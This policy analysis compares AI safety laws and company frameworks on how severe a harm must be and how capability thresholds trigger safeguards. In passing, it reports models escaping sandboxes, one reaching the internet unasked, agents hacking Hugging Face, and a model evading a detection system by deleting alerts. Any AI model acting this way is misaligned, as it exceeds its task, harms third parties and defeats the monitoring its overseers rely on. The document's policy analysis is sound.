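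Even a good definition would leave some cases unclear. The day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That would probably be a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had a less clear case in April, according to KQED, when a researcher asked an early Mythos model to escape from its closed environment and report back. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do. Only that last step looks like a loss of control, and a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it was enough.

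### Proposed changes and the first counts

The state definitions have not changed since the hack, although Newsom's advisers have recommended expanding incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act's text is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, but its drafters must have written most of it earlier. KQED reports that State Senator Scott Wiener still considers SB 53 strong but thinks more work remains.

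If Congress created a federal reporting rule, existing law in California and New York would let each state avoid duplicate paperwork by designating the federal rule, provided it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that followed the federal rule would then comply with the state's, but would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

No state has yet published a count of critical safety incidents. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so the total could be zero even if there had been many escapes in which nobody was injured. New York's first report is due in 2028. Illinois's is due on January 1, 2029, according to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

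## How severe must an outcome be under AI companies' own policies?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the "severe harm" it is meant to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Read literally, that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, which is about 40 times California's threshold for people and 200 times its threshold for money. The current version dates from April 15, 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

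Few past attacks would meet OpenAI's definition. The nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 or 14 people, depending on the count, and seriously injured about 50 more. Those casualties would meet California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, a twentieth of what OpenAI's definition requires. The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would qualify.

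OpenAI's policy used to be vaguer about how many people must be harmed. The first version, a beta from December 2023, used the term "catastrophic risk" and also referred to hundreds of billions of dollars, but for people it required the severe harm or death of "many individuals". That could be read as covering the 66 victims of the railway station attack. The 2025 wording excludes them, so the definition is now clearer and probably narrower.

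### Why severity isn't enough

OpenAI formally tracks a capability, which means testing models for it and preparing safeguards, only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The path could lead to harm on the scale of the definition.
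4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, with those resources or at that cost using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Three categories meet OpenAI's criteria for formal tracking: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons don't, although a nuclear attack would clearly cause severe harm. OpenAI studies them as a "research category" instead, probably because the risk is hard to measure. It notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

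OpenAI included persuasion on its tracked list in 2023 and removed it in the 2025 revision. The company said it would handle the risk through its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring of released models (Fortune, 2025).

The criteria suggest why. The earlier example of a party lying privately to five million voters could well be net new, because no party could have afforded that many tailored conversations in 2021. But it would probably not meet the third criterion, because the harm doesn't fit a definition based on deaths and financial damage. It would probably not meet the fifth either, because the campaign would work gradually, giving opponents and journalists time to answer it.

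There are two objections to that reasoning. Voters who learn after an election that someone deceived them can't rerun it, and a government that wins this way might change the rules before the next one. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because faster research could outrun human oversight, and that route to harm is also gradual and indirect. The company can answer that losing control of an AI system might be irreversible, while losing an election usually isn't.

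### Policies that rely on words

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (3.4, July 8, 2026) gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk. This sounds like a higher threshold than OpenAI's, but Anthropic gives no figure. It comes closest in a footnote about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, so the footnote implies a threshold of millions of deaths.

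The footnote covers only that one threat, and the policy describes the others differently. For misaligned systems, those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt at the time. For automated research, it is concerned with rapid progress that could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power.

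Anthropic used to define a catastrophic risk as an event with 1,000 or more fatalities, according to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policy with government guidance. This figure allowed IAPS to compare Anthropic's thresholds with the risks that other industries tolerate. One survey it cites found maximum tolerances for events of that size ranging from one in 10,000 a year to one in 10 billion a year. Such a wide range gives only loose guidance, but even that comparison isn't possible for the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which has no equivalent figure.

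The argument for defining severity in words rather than numbers is that some of the worst outcomes have no obvious death toll. For example, a threshold of 1,000 deaths would not cover a small group using AI to seize permanent control of a country without violence.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant but not severe" harm. Its glossary defines neither, which helps to explain why the outside reviewers of one of the company's safety cases had to build their own definition. Several of its main thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and there are two ways to read that. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000:

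additional expected harm = 10,000 × (0.002 − 0.001) = 10 deaths a year

Ten deaths a year probably isn't enough if the expected harm must be severe, but the model qualifies if only the attack must be severe. The second reading makes more sense, because the first would let the company disregard a model that doubled the chance of an enormous attack.

The lower category, new in this version, is a useful addition. A model that could help with an attack like the one at the railway station might plausibly pose a risk of significant but not severe harm, so Google DeepMind would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it widely. The company requires a safety case only for the higher category. It has set thresholds for the lower category for weapons and misalignment, but not yet for cyberattacks or manipulation. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework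 v3.1*, finds the update an improvement overall but the framework still reliant on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability. Leaving "severe" undefined makes this problem worse, because the company decides both what the word means and whether a model poses that level of risk.

Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation, though it calls its threshold exploratory. It acknowledges that such harm develops relatively slowly and that society has ways to defend itself. Much the same considerations seem to count against tracking persuasion under OpenAI's criteria, but Google DeepMind uses them only to argue against costly security measures.

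Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 7, 2026) defines catastrophic outcomes as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects on humanity. Its four criteria for including a risk closely resemble OpenAI's five, and OpenAI credits an earlier Meta policy as a source. Meta says some catastrophic harms may not meet the criteria because they unfold gradually or are partly fixable, and it leaves those to its other safety processes.

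Meta's specific outcomes are much less extreme than its general definition requires. The cyber outcomes include "significant financial loss", and one scenario involves stealing a single company's critical intellectual property. Another covers large-scale fraud and scams, which fits the two million separate frauds that fall outside California's definition fairly well. It's hard to see how the theft of one company's trade secrets could be devastating for humanity, so Meta's staff must either apply the general definition loosely or look only for much bigger versions of these crimes.

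For loss of control, the outcomes Meta wants to prevent are losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, but doesn't try to describe it. This approach gives staff something they can test and avoids having to guess how many people an uncontrolled model might hurt.

METR's December 2025 comparison quotes the main definitions used by Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, none of which includes a number of deaths or dollars. Amazon refers to "severe public safety risks". Microsoft's definition for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers significant help to someone trying to develop and use such a weapon, with no minimum severity of harm, so its policy is potentially broader than OpenAI's in this area. xAI does use numbers, but they are for assessing models, largely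 through benchmark scores, and don't specify how large a disaster the company is trying to prevent.

| Company policy | Version | How it states severity | Deaths or dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | April 15, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | July 8, 2026 | Existential threats, destabilised global systems | No figure; one comparison with COVID-19 |
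| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | April 17, 2026 | Severe, or significant but not severe | No figure |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | April 7, 2026 | Large-scale, devastating, potentially irreversible | No figure in the definition |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | As quoted in December 2025 | Severe public safety risks | No figure quoted |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | As quoted in December 2025 | Help with developing and using a weapon | No minimum in the weapons definition |
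| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | As quoted in December 2025 | Malicious use and loss of control | No figure quoted; numbers apply to tests |

### One document for the law and another for the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to meet California's requirement for a published framework, and each has kept its own definitions in an older document.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. It is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI writes there that its older *Preparedness Framework* "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. The older policy can therefore apply to a dangerous model that is too small for the law to cover.

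When Anthropic announced its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it described the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as its voluntary policy, reflecting what it considers best practice even where this differs from the law. In a June 2026 proposal for legislation, however, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. The company therefore favours a threshold of about 50 people for legislation and a much higher bar for its own policy. These positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because a government may want to hear about dangers that aren't a company's highest priority.

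The legal documents also cover some harms that the voluntary ones don't. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, none of which has its own entry in the table of thresholds in its voluntary policy. OpenAI's governance framework brings back manipulation, which the EU Code requires signatories to assess. But OpenAI says its method for assessing manipulation is at an early stage. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better than testing beforehand. The Code calls for measurable tiers, so the AI Office may not be satisfied with this.

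OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" differently in two documents. In the *Preparedness Framework* it means thousands of victims, but in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it includes a risk of "greater than 50 fatalities". An employee who applied the first meaning to the second document would set the threshold far too high.

OpenAI's phrase about fatalities also leaves out the serious injuries that count under SB 53. This matters most for chemical weapons, which often injure far more people than they kill. An attack like the one in Tokyo would meet the law's test but not OpenAI's paraphrase. The paraphrase is broader than the law in another way, because it isn't limited to harm from the kinds of conduct the law lists.

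The difference between thousands of victims and 50 may also matter less in practice. OpenAI copied the upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons in its legal document almost word for word from the *Preparedness Framework*. It lowered the severity threshold by a factor of 40 without changing the capabilities a model needs to reach those tiers. The original capability thresholds may already have been low enough, because the same ability can produce a small attack or a large one, or OpenAI may simply have reused the tests it had.

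### Is a high bar a good idea?

OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size. Rough arithmetic supports this. A one in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people means an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year, compared with ten for a one in ten chance each year of an attack that kills 100. A safety team that divided its time equally between the two would give the epidemic too little attention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, points out that nuclear energy, finance and national security also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

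The main objection to a high bar is that it leaves many serious harms to ordinary product rules. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion, five times as much as NotPetya, wouldn't count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says its other safety measures address many harms below the bar, and for such harms Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal effects. Those measures may work well, but a usage policy mostly restricts what customers may do, whereas a safety framework can also stop the company from releasing a model before its safeguards are ready.

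This objection is weaker than it looks for weapons, because the model that coached the station attackers would reach OpenAI's threshold for chemical threats. The company would have to apply safeguards even though an attack of that size is far below its definition of severe harm. The objection is much stronger for persuasion, because the *Preparedness Framework* sets no threshold for it. Some companies don't separate large and small harms this sharply. METR notes that the policies of Cohere and NVIDIA don't focus solely on catastrophic risk, and NVIDIA's includes large-scale unlawful discrimination.

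Even a very precise definition of severe harm doesn't guarantee strong precautions, because the company can still have a lot of freedom in deciding how to respond. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the standard for safeguards on models at the "High" level "super vague", because it requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without making clear how much assurance would be enough. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

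### Which promises the law can enforce

SB 53 penalises large developers that don't follow their published frameworks, so California's attorney general can act if OpenAI breaks a promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework* or Anthropic breaks one in its compliance framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says this turns a patchwork of self-regulation into concrete duties for roughly five to eight companies.

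But those duties cover only what a company puts in its legal document. The *Preparedness Framework* and the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which contain the companies' own definitions, are voluntary. The *Preparedness Framework* seems unlikely to be enforceable, because OpenAI clearly identifies its governance framework as the document that California requires. A lawyer might argue otherwise, because OpenAI says in the governance framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to either company's policy if it contained something false.

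Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. Keeping some commitments in a separate, voluntary policy limits that benefit. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, but the commitment was in the voluntary policy. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, but another company might be less open about changing a policy that it treats as voluntary.

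This gives companies a reason to put cautious, easily met promises in the legal document and more ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. A company facing penalties for every broken promise might not make ambitious ones at all, so this arrangement has a benefit, but it also means the public can rely less on the more ambitious promises.

OpenAI's legal document includes a promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. An attorney general could probably prove that a company skipped a promised test, but would find it much harder to prove that the company accepted too much risk after running the test.

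## How do capability thresholds stand in for deaths and dollars?

Most company policies rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as coaching a novice through making a nerve agent. An ability matters only because of the deaths or damage it might cause, so a company has to infer the potential harm from the ability.

### From a feared attack to a test score

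According to Google DeepMind's account, which METR quotes, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets its capability thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. It then has to find tests that show whether a model has those abilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a programming model, contains an unusually complete example for cyberattacks:

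1. **Outcome.** OpenAI wants to prevent severe harm, as its *Preparedness Framework* defines it.
2. **Scenario.** Attackers use a model to run sustained campaigns of disruption, coercion or large-scale theft, as opposed to occasional crimes such as phishing.
3. **Ability.** OpenAI studied past incidents and found that each one took three skills: finding advanced exploits (ways of using a software flaw), automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection.
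4. **Threshold.** A model is "High", the lower of OpenAI's two levels, if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important flaws.
5. **Tests.** OpenAI uses one benchmark per skill. Professional hacking puzzles test the search for exploits, simulated networks called Cyber Range test whole attacks, and CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, tests consistency.

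The evidence linking capabilities to harm is weakest for the largest harms. OpenAI says the incidents it studied involved severe harm, but even NotPetya fell far short of the company's definition of that term. OpenAI presumably learned which skills matter from attacks much smaller than the ones it wants to prevent.

OpenAI acknowledges that the tests also have gaps. The puzzles have scripted solutions, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt an intruder. OpenAI therefore treats passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

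GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It completed 12 of the 15 simulated attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, where one success in 16 tries counted as completing an attack. On CVE-Bench it scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI had judged the predecessor too inconsistent to be rated High. If that judgment was based on CVE-Bench, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 separated the two ratings.

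Other results pointed the other way. The security company Irregular gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them. But one of the model's three Cyber Range failures is debatable, because it first succeeded by a route OpenAI hadn't intended, which wouldn't matter to a real attacker. The task was to evade a network's detection system, and the model did so by finding a key in a log and deleting the alerts. OpenAI then closed the loophole, and the model failed.

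OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out High capability and applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

### How many deaths is an ability worth?

The expected-harm formula that Anterola and colleagues use can also connect an ability to the deaths it adds, once the deaths expected without AI are subtracted:

extra deaths a year = attempts × rise in the chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and that a successful attack kills 500 people. These numbers are invented. The model then adds 20 × 0.02 × 500, or 200 deaths a year on average.

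Doubling any input doubles the answer, but people know some inputs much better than others. The next table varies one input at a time over invented ranges that a reasonable person might defend.

| Input changed | Low value | Extra deaths a year | High value | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 5 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Rise in the chance of success | 0.2 percentage points | 20 | 10 percentage points | 1,000 |
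| Deaths per success | 20 | 8 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

In the model, setting all three inputs to their low values gives one additional death every five years, and setting all three to their high values gives 250,000 a year.

Tests of a model help only with the middle row, and only partly. A laboratory trial can show whether novices complete the steps with the model's help, but not whether they could obtain the materials or spread the result. The number of deaths per success makes the most difference, and it depends on the pathogen, the place and the medical response. Companies account for it roughly, by naming a type of weapon in the threshold. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds refers to new agents as dangerous as those in the US government's most serious class, and OpenAI thinks such new agents could kill millions.

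The number of attempts also depends on the model. If easier attacks tempted 20 more groups to try, there would be 40 × 0.03 × 500 = 600 deaths a year with the model and 20 × 0.01 × 500 = 100 without it. The model would then add 500 deaths a year, compared with 200 if the number of attempts stayed at 20.

With a threshold, a company doesn't have to argue about these inputs before every release. But nobody can tell from a threshold how many deaths it represents, or whether two companies' thresholds represent similar numbers.

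### What crossing a threshold requires

| Company and threshold | What the model can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Meet its High standard for security, and for misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
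| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human help | Halt further development until it has specified Critical safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt, as above |
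| OpenAI, Critical, AI self-improvement | Fully automate AI research | Halt, as above |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Help groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Make a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before wide release |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security |
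| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare specialist that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk |
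| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse critical development work, test alignment, and publish externally reviewed reports |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

OpenAI's Critical level is the only one in the table that requires a halt to development. Read literally, the framework lets development resume once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, even if it hasn't applied them yet. But the framework also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so OpenAI presumably has to apply them too.

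Anthropic's commitment to delay development applies only if it has, or will soon have, a model past its AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is fixed at the best AI models of 2023, just as OpenAI's baseline for novices is fixed at 2021. Fixing the date is sensible because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, ten models in a row could each add one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success without any of them looking dangerous.

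A company can also fail to do what its threshold requires. According to an independent commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its filters and revised down its past assessment of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law by not following its own framework. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

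The dispute is about the extra requirement that High cyber models have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. OpenAI argued that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card.

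The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's table of thresholds lists the safeguards without any condition. The words about autonomy are in the next column, where they describe only one of the risks from such a model. OpenAI's reading does partly fit the rule's purpose, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to escape human control.

But OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. On autonomy, it admitted it had no definitive test, then relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment to conclude that the model lacked the ability. Its system card says the Cyber Range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have needed the safeguards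 on either reading.

A court would also need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, because the requirement concerns internal use, not public release. And it would have to decide which document was binding. OpenAI didn't publish its separate governance framework until May, so in February SB 53 probably required it to follow the *Preparedness Framework*.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose its own plan and follow it. Vague wording in the plan makes even that requirement easier to meet. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but it's unclear whether they would treat a safety framework the same way.

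### Astra and the Critical threshold

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that several safety advocates thought the models involved had reached Critical. OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's questions about this. Johnston acknowledged some room for dispute, because one way of reaching Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough.

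That phrase doesn't apply to the other way of reaching Critical, which is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. The agents arguably did this, though nobody gave them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target because its credentials were exposed. OpenAI doesn't define "novel" or "hardened" precisely enough to settle whether the attack qualifies.

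On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, at High. It also said OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development that had no part in the attack. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

OpenAI tightened security around Astra and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. It also paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. These steps fall short of the halt to development that its framework prescribes for Critical models. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, or that it was already specifying the safeguards by setting stricter controls. The first defence is awkward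 because in February OpenAI applied the full High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex when it could not rule out that the model had reached High.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and described stronger safeguards for its release.

Astra is good evidence for capability thresholds. OpenAI took expensive precautions based on test results before release, rather than waiting for someone to use the model in an attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra compute needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

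OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence that outsiders can rely on capability thresholds, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided how much work to pause. It did also promise to involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing.

Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The company had an innocent reason to do so, although changing the rules just as a model reaches the top level invites suspicion. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt until it had specified Critical safeguards, which that version left for later.

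OpenAI may be starting to rely less on thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, describes new safeguards that would affect how fast the company develops models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. A company would then have to argue that training was safe even if nobody could agree on whether the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI presents full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

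### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in its February 2026 rewrite. One reason it gave was what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". It had expected to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but as its models approached thresholds, it was unsure whether they had.

Biology was the clearest case. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

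In OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.3-Codex, every model tested beat the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments but did worse than the median expert at correcting published laboratory protocols.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It found that its uncertainty weakened its public case, and that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that it could meet the policy's later requirements alone, citing a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone would let developers with weaker protections set the pace.

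Williams and Freund also argue that if crossing a threshold means a very costly safeguard or a pause, a company has an incentive to decide that it hasn't crossed it.

They also object that without the commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argue that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. They also think it could have promised more by itself, such as a minimum level of safety staffing or board approval for the most capable models. They worried less than some critics did about losing the pause, because a footnote in the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Overall, they came to prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company would not keep.

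Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't by itself justify weaker consequences. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons, it applied the safeguards anyway and said the burden was reasonable. The stronger argument for weaker consequences is that the burden could grow at higher levels, where treating every uncertain case as a crossing could mean stopping altogether.

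### The AI research threshold

Anthropic tracks faster AI research, which doesn't kill anyone directly, because rapid progress could bring all the other dangers before anyone can prepare for them.

Before the rewrite, the company's first threshold in this area was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The rewrite removed the threshold two weeks later.

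Anthropic appears to have moved the threshold because a model was about to cross it. But it had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every stronger model, so it remained committed to some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

The new threshold was progress fast enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth in models' abilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant growth in abilities.

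Doubling the pace of AI progress can take much more than doubling the amount of research work. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The company revised the threshold again in July. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at normal. AI would have doubled the pace, but this would not count under the July wording. The change makes sense if the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also excludes a company that already depends on AI for half its progress, where human oversight might be just as weak.

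The doubling now counts only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it and further acceleration looks likely. OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher. It requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace.

### A threshold met by expectation

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

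The measurements can't settle such a close call. By October, METR estimated that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also stopped distinguishing between models, because the models scored too well. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

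On November 10, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not seem to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect".

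Including expectations is sensible because a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores months after the research behind it, so a company that waited for proof would apply its precautions late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date or an expected rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the redactions included forecasts for future models.

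It is also unclear how much the declaration changes. Anthropic must now pursue the plans in the table above, but its policy doesn't require it to slow down. Some further duties, such as an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If Anthropic expects a doubling but doesn't think any existing model has crossed the threshold, it could argue that none is highly capable yet.

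Outside review has already been useful. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

The November declaration fits the argument about incentives fairly well. Under the old policy, announcing that a threshold had been crossed could have led to a pause, and Anthropic never announced a crossing for AI research. Once the consequences were milder, it announced one without definite proof. A critic could answer that the company became candid only when doing so would do it little harm.

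In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would rather they stuck to it even then, though he also expects them to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that technically falls short of the threshold.

Some revision is unavoidable, because the people who write a threshold have never seen a model that meets it. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after the rewrite, and it records the changes publicly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists its new thresholds for AI research and for new weapons among the changes since February. Readers can therefore see that a threshold has changed, but not whether the company would have changed it if no model had been close to meeting it. A partial remedy would be to apply a looser threshold only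 to models whose training begins after the change, so that a company couldn't loosen the rule for a model it had already tested.

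## How do insurers and reinsurers decide that a loss is a catastrophe?

Insurers care more about how many of their policyholders a harm hits at once than about how severe it is. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of making a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, totaling $10 million, and in nearly every year the total will be between $7 million and $13 million. If a single software fault would cause all the claims together, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion and otherwise owes nothing. Setting aside $20 million for claims would keep the insurer safe if the claims were independent, but the shared fault would eventually bankrupt it.

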